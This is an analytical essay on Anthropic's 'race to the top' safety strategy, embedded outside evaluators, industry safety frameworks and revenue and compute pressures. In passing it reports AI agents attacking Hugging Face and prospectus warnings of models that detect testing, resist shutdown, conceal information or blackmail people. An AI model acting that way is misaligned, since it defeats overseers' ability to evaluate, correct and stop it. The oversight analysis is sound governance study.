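Lifland concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary, because making superintelligence safe will take many years and America's lead is much shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail. Anthropic would build the lead before negotiating, because it thinks talks go best when America is far ahead. That approach requires the same people to hold China back for years and ask for its help, and the reaction in Beijing in September suggests how difficult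 that will be.

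## Making safety something companies compete on

A careful company can protect the world from its own models, but to protect it from other companies' models, it has to change how those companies behave. Amodei believes competition can do this through what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company gains by adopting a safety practice and its rivals adopt it too so as not to lose out. In a race to the bottom, each company instead cuts safety because it expects its rivals to do so.

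Amodei wrote in November 2026 that by making safety something companies compete on, he means "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and using "market-like forces" to spread them. He rejected reading the phrase as a plan to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. A company could lead the field in capability and still fail to make safety something companies compete on, if no rival copied anything it did.

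A company that advertises its safety wants customers to think that its product is the only safe one, whereas a company trying to start a race to the top wants its rivals to catch up on safety, even though it then loses whatever edge its safety practices gave it. The race is therefore working only if other companies improve their safety in ways they otherwise would not have, and rising sales at Anthropic are not evidence of that.

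### How the pressure works

Amodei's main example is hiring. Anthropic becomes known for some practice, which he calls X, and a researcher with several offers picks Anthropic partly because of X. Amodei then asks the new recruit to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, other companies almost always become "much more interested in X". His request gives away a hiring advantage that a company would keep secret if it only wanted to win recruits.

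The story is plausible, because few people can train frontier models and those who can have a choice of employers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public assessment when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. But Amodei doesn't name a practice, a rival or an occasion, so outsiders can't check his account. Mowshowitz also worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice because they think the company likes to hear it, and that rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

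Staff can also put pressure on the leading company. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Amodei called in September for slower development, after researchers left Anthropic and voiced fears about the technology.

Amodei makes a weaker claim about customers and the press, where he says a similar dynamic operates "sometimes". A bank that gets a security commitment from one AI company can ask the others for the same, and a reporter can ask those companies why they have not made it. Customers mostly care about failures that would hurt them directly, such as leaked data. They have less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would affect everyone, so their pressure probably leads companies to adopt security measures more readily than alignment work.

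Published methods can spread without pressure, because rivals can use them. Companies can also share their tests directly, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in August 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

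Competition on safety should spread inexpensive practices more readily than expensive ones, because a company has reason to match a rival's practice only if doing so costs less than the recruits, customers and goodwill it would otherwise lose. Publishing a policy easily meets that condition, but holding back a finished model for months may not.

### Why leading cuts both ways

Rivals respond to whichever company is ahead, which gives the leader influence over them but also, as Amodei concedes, accelerates AI development. They copy whatever draws good job candidates away from them to the leader, and when they lose customers to its newest model, they hurry to release one as good.

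On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR had spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, and Amodei published his call to slow down in the middle of that period. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

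Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the material was commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement in full. The race to the top depends partly on companies publishing detailed analyses of risk, but here the details that would let outsiders judge the risk would also help rivals speed up. McCandlish's reason is a good one, though a company that only wanted to protect a trade secret could also give it.

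Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards "the top" on safety. In his view the second doesn't make up for the first, because Anthropic's own safety standards are still far too low. Judging whether he is right requires knowing how much of Anthropic's safety practice its rivals have copied.

### Safety frameworks

Safety frameworks look like the clearest success. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, days before a summit in Seoul where companies promised governments they would publish such policies. Most of the other frameworks appeared after the summit, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had one.

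The frameworks resemble each other. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. It also found that eleven covered the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Some differences remain. Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use, while xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores.

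Imitation is only one explanation for the similarity between the policies. METR published a description of what such policies should contain on 26 September 2023, so companies that wrote theirs later had a template that did not come from a competitor. After Seoul, they also had a promise to governments to keep. The laws in California and the European Union that now require frameworks came too late to explain the early ones, since by February 2025 METR could already list policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The laws may even partly support Amodei's argument, because legislators built on documents that companies had first written voluntarily.

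In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks. Their 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The study also offers a rough test of the race to the top. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%. If companies copied each other's best practices thoroughly, their scores would cluster near that figure, but the median was a third of it. Anthropic scored 20 points below it, so it had not copied all of its rivals' good practices either.

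The gap was widest in governance, where the best available practices added up to 75% and the median company scored 20%. This fits poorly with Amodei's theory. Naming a risk officer or setting up an internal audit requires no new science, and there are examples to follow in other industries, so these practices should be among the easiest to copy. Yet only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

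The scores measure what the documents promise, so they leave out anything a company does but hasn't written down. Some of the twelve companies also barely compete with Anthropic for staff. Even so, the scores suggest that the idea of having a framework has spread much further than the contents of the best frameworks.

If rivals copy Anthropic when it tightens a policy, they may also follow when it loosens one. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could lower theirs too. The closest thing to a later grading is the Future of Life Institute's broader scorecard, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which again ranked Anthropic first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind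 and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

### Embedded evaluators, from promise to delivery

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner with continuing access, similar to an employee's, to a company's systems and staff. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting a team of them. They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. He asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. On the same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators.

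According to Río Negro's *Google respaldó una pausa en la inteligencia artificial* (2026), Hassabis endorsed the essay and pointed to Google's own plan for an industry standards body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Two weeks earlier, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) had described another kind of outside check at Google DeepMind. Evaluators test a model inside a cryptographically secure environment, where Google cannot see their questions. This stops a company from training its model to pass the test, but it does not show how the company behaves.

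Outsiders already had some of this access before September. In the spring, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Under the promise, outside access would be permanent and would cover the company's conduct as well as its models.

Negotiations over the details were difficult. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The evaluators demanded control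 of their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes them. OpenAI's agreements followed on 16 November. The fullest was with Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms.

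| | The September promise | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Ongoing and "employee-like" | Six people, with company computers, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk teams | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Part of employee-like access | Staff may share what they would tell a colleague, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
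| Publishing | Key findings "without editorial control" | No veto; Anthropic may redact narrow categories, and METR may dispute the redactions in public | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential details, and Apollo needs its attestation to publish what staff say unless it can establish the point independently |

Anthropic's terms for METR come much closer to the promise, but they apply only to METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, gets a narrow task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty for its work, and Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The evaluators' letter objects to that kind of tie.

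OpenAI's other agreements are narrower than Apollo's. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot tell the public what it learns about internal-only models. Goodfire will study models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, the first task on Amodei's list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

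The atmosphere at OpenAI may matter as much as the contracts. In October the company fired three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whoever is right, staff who watched this happen will probably be careful about what they tell evaluators.

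Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Unlike AI evaluators, bank examiners are public officials whom the bank cannot choose and who can demand documents by law. They mostly keep their findings confidential, because they can order a bank to change. An AI evaluator can only publish its findings, so each redaction weakens its only sanction. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, and he does not think six people can audit a frontier company.

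Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may also soften what they write. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They stood by their findings but said that fear of deterring companies from inviting evaluators had influenced some of their drafting and redactions. METR takes no payment from AI companies but still felt this pressure, so refusing their money does not remove it.

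Outsiders with deep access to a company's internal data have nevertheless found things the company would not have chosen to publicise. In its November review of Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish says this review began before the September promise and was separate from it, so the promise can't be credited with the finding.

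### Imitation or common pressure

If rivals are copying Anthropic, they should adopt a practice soon after it does and before outsiders demand it. OpenAI's promise fits this pattern, because it came 17 days before the White House accord in which six companies agreed to use an independent external auditor or evaluator. But the two companies had suffered the same shock. OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it had reason to offer some outside scrutiny whatever Anthropic did. The shock explains why Altman promised something, but not why he used Amodei's phrase, "employee-like access".

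The programme that OpenAI delivered in November is harder to attribute. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented it as meeting the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which suggests that OpenAI was responding to pressure that the companies shared. But the accord does not specify how reviews should work, so the idea of placing evaluators inside the company cannot have come from it. Most likely, OpenAI took the format from Anthropic and went through with it partly because of government pressure.

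The best evidence that companies copy each other's safety practices would be their adopting details that no rule requires. Anthropic had an executive risk officer, but no law forced its rivals to appoint one, and by December 2025 hardly any had. Comparing companies would also help show whether competition or law caused a change. Competition for recruits should affect OpenAI and Google DeepMind more than a company that seldom loses candidates to Anthropic, while a legal deadline should affect every company it covers at about the same time.

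Companies often ask candidates why they declined an offer, and internal records of their answers could help test Amodei's theory further. If candidates mentioned a safety practice, and managers then cited those answers when adopting it, he would have strong evidence. He could publish Anthropic's half of this record by listing, without names, which practices recruits cited and when.

### Matching the label without the practice

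A rival may find it cheaper to look safe than to be safe. Suppose it gains V if everyone believes that it has adopted a practice. The real practice costs C, a convincing label costs c, and a share q of the people it wants to impress can tell the two apart. The practice is then worth V − C to the rival, and the label is worth (1 − q)V − c. The practice is the better choice only if

qV > C − c.

If V is 10, C is 6 and c is 1, more than half the audience must be able to spot the difference. When few people can, the objection is right and competition mostly produces labels.

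Researchers can judge a company's safety work better than customers or reporters can, because they know what the work involves and have friends at other companies. This makes hiring the most promising of Amodei's channels, though it works less well if companies punish staff who talk to outsiders.

Embedded evaluators matter more than most practices because they raise q for all the others. A team inside a company lets outsiders learn whether the company follows its framework and whether its risk reports are honest. Mowshowitz doubts that any specification for risk reports could stop a determined company from gaming them, and he notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law alongside its own policy. He also credits Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google with reports that reveal embarrassing facts about themselves, which a report that served only as a label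 would be unlikely to include.

The same problem arises with evaluators, since "embedded" can describe a six-week project or a permanent team. A common scale would distinguish the two. AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January 2026 by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has defined four levels of assurance for audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Even a thorough audit has limits, because test results may not carry over to other settings, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

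A borrowed label can still be useful. Altman promised access in specific terms, so when OpenAI announced less, Von Arx, Mowshowitz and the three dismissed researchers could say precisely what was missing. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, with broader access and information about how test results affect decisions to release a model. If it happens on those terms, the label will have helped bring OpenAI somewhat closer to the practice it names.

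## Revenue as a means to the mission and as a pressure on it

Rivals pay most attention to companies at the frontier, so a company that wants to raise the industry's standards has a reason to stay there. Amodei made this point in the autumn of 2026 to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had publicly asked what kind of company Anthropic was. In the reply, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is ...". Staying at the frontier now costs tens of billions of dollars a year.

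### Why a safety-minded company would want customers

Some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need those models to study them. Training one takes more computing power than any charity or university can pay for, but customers can pay for it, and so can investors who expect customers later. Customers also bring influence, since rivals and officials have little reason to listen to a company that nobody buys from. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei has said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company".

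The prospectus contains some support for the claim that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic warns investors that its models may notice when someone is testing them, which limits how well the company can judge their safety. A weaker model would not pose that problem. But researchers can study a frontier model without owning the company that made it, as METR and Apollo Research do.

Influence does not always require customers. METR sells no models, yet its 2023 description of a good safety framework gave companies a template. Anthropic overstated how much influence depends on being first when it said, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei has since agreed that the company could have handled that remark better, and he concedes in his November essay that a company in second place still has some influence.

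The argument also leaves open how much revenue is enough. It justifies as much as a company needs to stay at the frontier, and that amount rises each time a rival spends more.

### How the same money could bend decisions

The opposite claim is that a company which needs revenue for its safety work will tend to protect that revenue when it conflicts with safety. Because revenue supports the safety work, the company's leaders can sincerely describe almost any profitable decision as good for safety in the long run.

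Anthropic's need for revenue puts pressure on it to keep releasing new models. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report from a draft of the prospectus that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue. Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei published his call for slower development. The release did not break a promise, because he had asked for the whole industry to slow down, but it shows how little room this cadence leaves Anthropic to delay a model.

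The pressure also affects the research that Anthropic considers most dangerous. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, which means using AI models to build more capable ones in a repeating cycle. Anthropic says that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. But it also warns that such progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds the warning that models could pass their flaws on to their successors in ways that would be hard to detect or fix.

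Other passages describe models that might resist shutdown, conceal information or blackmail people to keep themselves running. Anthropic adds that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe. Lists like this are partly a legal precaution. The warnings about recursive self-improvement are more informative, because Anthropic describes it as both necessary for commercial success and a way the company could lose control of safety.

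A company's pricing also affects what it wants customers to do. Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion of its $4.6 billion in 2025 revenue from usage-based pricing and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Under usage-based pricing, Anthropic earns more when customers give longer tasks to more AI agents and let them work for hours without human intervention. That gives the company a financial interest in greater AI autonomy, which makes errors and misaligned models more dangerous.

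The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* points out that Anthropic describes ordinary users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude at home press their employers to buy it. The company also admits that nobody fully understands how regular use affects mental health and cognitive development. Dropbox, Slack and Zoom used the same sales strategy, but their products' effects on early users were less uncertain.

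### The memo on Gulf money

In July 2025 Amodei told Anthropic's staff on Slack that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, even though this would "enrich dictators". WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes from it. Anthropic had previously refused the region's money on moral and national security grounds, and Amodei had argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. He changed his mind because of the amount available, "easily $100B or more". He wrote that staying on the frontier without it would be "substantially harder". He said he was "not thrilled" about the downside, but that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

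He is franker in the memo than in his essays, naming the people who will profit and admitting that he dislikes it. According to WIRED, he worried that the prospect of investing in future rounds would give these governments some soft power over the company. He proposed that Anthropic take what it could get without making other concessions, and refuse if the investors asked for more. This limits the investors' influence only if the company's leaders resist a pressure that grows with each round.

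Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding rounds in September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, according to Darasha's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Abu Dhabi's MGX, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, joined both 2026 rounds and bought more shares at the listing. After the first day of trading, it had an unrealised gain of roughly $20 billion, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, as Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) notes. Refusing MGX's money would therefore not by itself have kept Abu Dhabi out of frontier AI, but Anthropic would not have added to Abu Dhabi's wealth.

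In hindsight, it is doubtful that Anthropic needed the money. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. But in July 2025 Amodei could not count on having that much. Anthropic had just made an operating loss of $2.14 billion in six months on revenue of $1.16 billion, and suppliers want evidence that a customer can pay before they sign ten-year contracts.

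### What the other leaders say about money

Altman has justified OpenAI's consumer products in much the same way. In October 2025, when people complained that its video app, Sora, had little to do with its mission, he replied on X that the company needed capital mostly to build AI that can do science. He said nearly all of its research effort went into AGI and that enjoyable products could help pay for the computing power.

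Altman changed his position on advertising. At Harvard in May 2024 he called ads a "last resort" and the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would put ads in ChatGPT. Anthropic responded in February with Super Bowl commercials whose tagline was "Ads are coming to AI, but not to Claude" (Combs, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*). Altman called the commercials dishonest, because OpenAI's rules forbid advertisers from influencing ChatGPT's answers. He added that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wants to reach billions of people who cannot pay for a subscription.

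His point about access is serious, since each answer costs money to produce and free users don't pay for it. The rule separating ads from answers also guards against the most obvious abuse. But a company that sells advertising earns more when people spend longer with its product, so even with this rule it has a reason to design answers that keep people using the product. Anthropic gave up little by renouncing ads, because most of its income comes from businesses that pay for usage.

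Altman said that OpenAI delayed its stock market listing to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The delay in raising money probably hurt OpenAI less than it would have a year earlier, because the company had raised $122 billion from private investors in March.

Zuckerberg reasons about money without claiming that it serves safety. He told the Access podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence arrived in three years and Meta had built for five, the company would be badly placed for what he considers the most important technology. Meta's advertising profits and his control of the shareholder votes let him act on this view. The reasoning may be sound for Meta alone, but if every company prefers overspending to arriving late,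 they raise one another's costs, and each needs more revenue to keep up.

Hassabis chose a different source of money when he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014. Google already had the business and data centres that DeepMind would otherwise have spent years trying to build. At Davos in January 2026, he said he was surprised that OpenAI had turned to ads so early, and suggested it might feel it needed more revenue. Google's own ads pay for much of his research, which made it easier for him to say this.

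A profitable parent company protects a laboratory from needing immediate revenue, but it can also draw the laboratory into defending the parent's existing business. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and threatened Google's search engine, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group and put the combined team to work on competing models. Hassabis says he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer. His group still competed commercially, although he faced less direct commercial pressure than Amodei or Altman.

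### What Anthropic earns and loses

The figures below, from Anthropic's prospectus, let readers check how tight its finances are. Financial Express reported the figures for the earlier periods, and TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* reported those for the nine months.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
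| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion |
| January to September 2026 | about $33 billion | $1.3 billion |

An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue. Anthropic's largest such costs are computing and infrastructure, which equaled 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*.

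The net loss for the same six months was $80.7 billion, mostly because of an accounting effect. Anthropic had raised money partly through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. If an investor lends a company $1 billion under a note that will convert into a fixed number of shares, and those shares triple in value, the company owes the investor shares worth $3 billion. Accounting rules require the company to record the extra $2 billion as a loss, although no cash has left the company. The better the company does, the larger this loss is. The debt disappears from the books when the investor takes the shares, but the conversion has a real cost for existing shareholders, who then own a smaller part of the company.

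Changes of this kind made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss. Other items outside its operations added about $7.6 billion. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs in those months totalled $8.95 billion, although Business Today attributes the net loss largely to data centres.

Anthropic is therefore close to breaking even and has a great deal of cash, so it can afford to turn down some business. It earned more than $1 billion in interest on that cash in the first half of the year (Muppidi and Hirsch, *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*). On the terms Anthropic (2026) announced, roughly $79 billion of the money raised in the listing went to the company, before fees, and the rest went to shareholders who sold.

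Anthropic's revenue is less secure than its cash. In 2025 two customers provided nearly a quarter of revenue, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 the five largest customers provided about a quarter, and none provided more than 10%. Revenue now depends less on one or two customers, but many large customers have no long-term contract and could leave at any time.

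Anthropic depends even more on the companies that bring it customers. In 2025, 47% of its sales went through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of every dollar. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that its partners' overlapping roles could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing power. If it slowed down against their wishes, it would disappoint companies that are also its investors and suppliers, as well as its sales agents.

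### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Companies must reserve computing power years ahead, before they know how many customers they will have. Press reports give very different totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend, mainly because they count different things.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $54.6 billion | Hosting and computing contracts that Anthropic could not cancel at the end of 2025 (Business Standard) |
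| More than $417 billion | All long-term commitments by early 2026, for 3.5 gigawatts of capacity (Business Standard) |
| About $450 billion | Cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of them impossible to cancel (*The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Mowshowitz) |
| $518 billion | Cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations in the September draft (The Korea Times) |
| Up to $807 billion | Contracts for computing power, chips and data centres, including some whose cost depends on conditions such as delivery (*The New York Times*, as cited by The Indian Express) |
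| About $900 billion | Computing purchases and leases together, with payments until 2045 (Business Today) |

The later public prospectus lists a little over $70 billion in commitments for the next 12 months, so the Korea Times cannot be right that the whole $518 billion falls in the coming year. The largest contracts are with SpaceX's AI business (up to $120.5 billion), Google ($111 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion). Anthropic has to pay Google and Amazon whether or not it uses their machines.

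The computing bill for the next 12 months matters most for judging the pressure. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Four quarters at that level would bring in about $67 billion, slightly less than the bill, and Anthropic would still have salaries to pay. Its cash could cover the gap for a while. But the contracts make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly, so Anthropic has in effect already committed money that it expects to earn from future models.

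Amodei told Patel in February that a company would go bankrupt if it bought enough computing power for the most optimistic forecast and its growth then came a year late. An investor described Anthropic's spending to Semafor as "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt. Caution about contracts also helps safety, because a company with fewer commitments has more freedom to wait.

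### What a six-week delay would cost

Anthropic reported in its prospectus that it had delayed training a new model over security concerns, a delay of six weeks. Its contract with SpaceX's AI business helps to show what such a decision costs. The company pays about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which it expected in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Six weeks is about 1.38 months, so the fees for that period are

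1.38 × $3.1 billion ≈ $4.3 billion.

Most of those chips would stay in use during a six-week delay in training. Anthropic uses its suppliers' chips both to train Claude and to run it for customers, as co-founder Tom Brown explained in a video for investors that Willison (2026) describes. The company could therefore move chips from training to serving customers or running safety tests. It owes SpaceX the fees either way, so the delay would not add them to its costs.

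Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic had reserved 30% of the chips to train the new model and could put two-thirds of those to other good use. The remaining 10% of the chips would sit idle, at a cost of about $430 million in fees. Suppose also that the new model would have raised monthly sales by 10%. At the third quarter's average of $5.6 billion a month, delaying the launch by six weeks would cost Anthropic about $770 million in revenue.

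If Anthropic paid only for the chips it used, it would save the $430 million, and the delay would cost it

$770 million − $430 million = $340 million.

Under a fixed contract it saves nothing, so the delay costs the full $770 million. The fixed fee is the same every month, yet in this example it more than doubles the cost of waiting. Anthropic can end the SpaceX contract from 2027, but it must give 90 days' notice and would owe about $9 billion more during that period, so cancelling would not help with a short delay.

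Even $770 million is less than 1% of the cash that Anthropic had in June, so an occasional delay of this length would not endanger it. A year-long delay could, especially if rivals kept releasing models and took its customers.

Some proposals for slowing AI development would reduce this cost by keeping the chips in use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates a slowdown in which capabilities research falls from 66% to 20% of a company's computing power, while 51% goes to serving customers. The company would keep earning money from its existing models. It would lose the extra revenue that better models bring, but it would not have to pay for idle data centres.

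### Whether safety sells

If customers reward safety, most of the conflict between mission and revenue disappears. Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that this is largely what happens. According to the summary of the interview in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he argued that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that avoiding disaster requires the same qualities. Anthropic was more careful with investors, writing in the draft prospectus that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, though it believed that "the market will reward it".

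Amodei's reply to Calvin gives examples in which the market did the opposite. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons block so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their more permissive models to biologists. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not sell them generally until June, when it had better protection against cyberattacks. In the meantime, selected partners used the models to repair their own systems. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost a good part of a several-month lead by waiting. He also cites its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

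Amodei chose these examples himself to defend his company. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic no choice in several cases. Competitors' sales pitches are the most persuasive evidence, because a rival would not advertise weaker restrictions on biology unless some customers wanted them.

The examples are still consistent with Amodei's claim about businesses, because customers pay mainly for protection against harm to themselves. A biologist gains almost nothing personally from a filter that stops a stranger from making a weapon, but has to put up with its refusals.

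Anthropic's results in the third quarter of 2026 also suggest that customers care more about capability than about a reputation for safety. Revenue grew by 45% over the quarter, which was slow by the company's standards, even though Anthropic remained the company best known for safety. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models were less useful than OpenAI's, and also mentions a possible summer lull.

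### How much computing goes to safety

Computing power is scarce, so how a company uses it shows its priorities better than a mission statement does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was about 12%, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*.

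The 6% excludes the computing power used to serve customers, so safety's share of the company's total was lower. But Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, so the figure understates safety work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also notes that some safety research needs people more than chips. The figure covers one week, which may not be typical, and the company did not disclose in the draft prospectus how much money it spends on safety.

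No rival appears to have published a comparable figure. OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the team responsible never received anything close to that. The two companies' percentages measure different things, but Anthropic at least published a result, even though many readers will find it low.

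Anthropic could double safety's share of research computing power from 6% to 12% by reducing capability research's share from 94% to 88%, a cut of only about 6%. It could instead take the computing power from customers, which would reduce revenue immediately but leave the pace of capability research unchanged.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this choice. Taking computing power from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers then wait longer for better models. Less is lost by taking the computing power from current customers if finishing the most capable systems would benefit customers greatly, and by taking it from capability research if the benefit would be small. In one set of assumptions, where catastrophe has a 25% probability at full speed, moving computing power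 from customers to safety early on lowers the probability to 14%. Cutting capability research as well lowers it by at most one more percentage point. These results depend heavily on how quickly extra computing power produces useful safety knowledge, which nobody has measured. If Gan's assumptions are roughly right, though, a company could greatly reduce the risk by serving its customers somewhat less, but it would lose sales.

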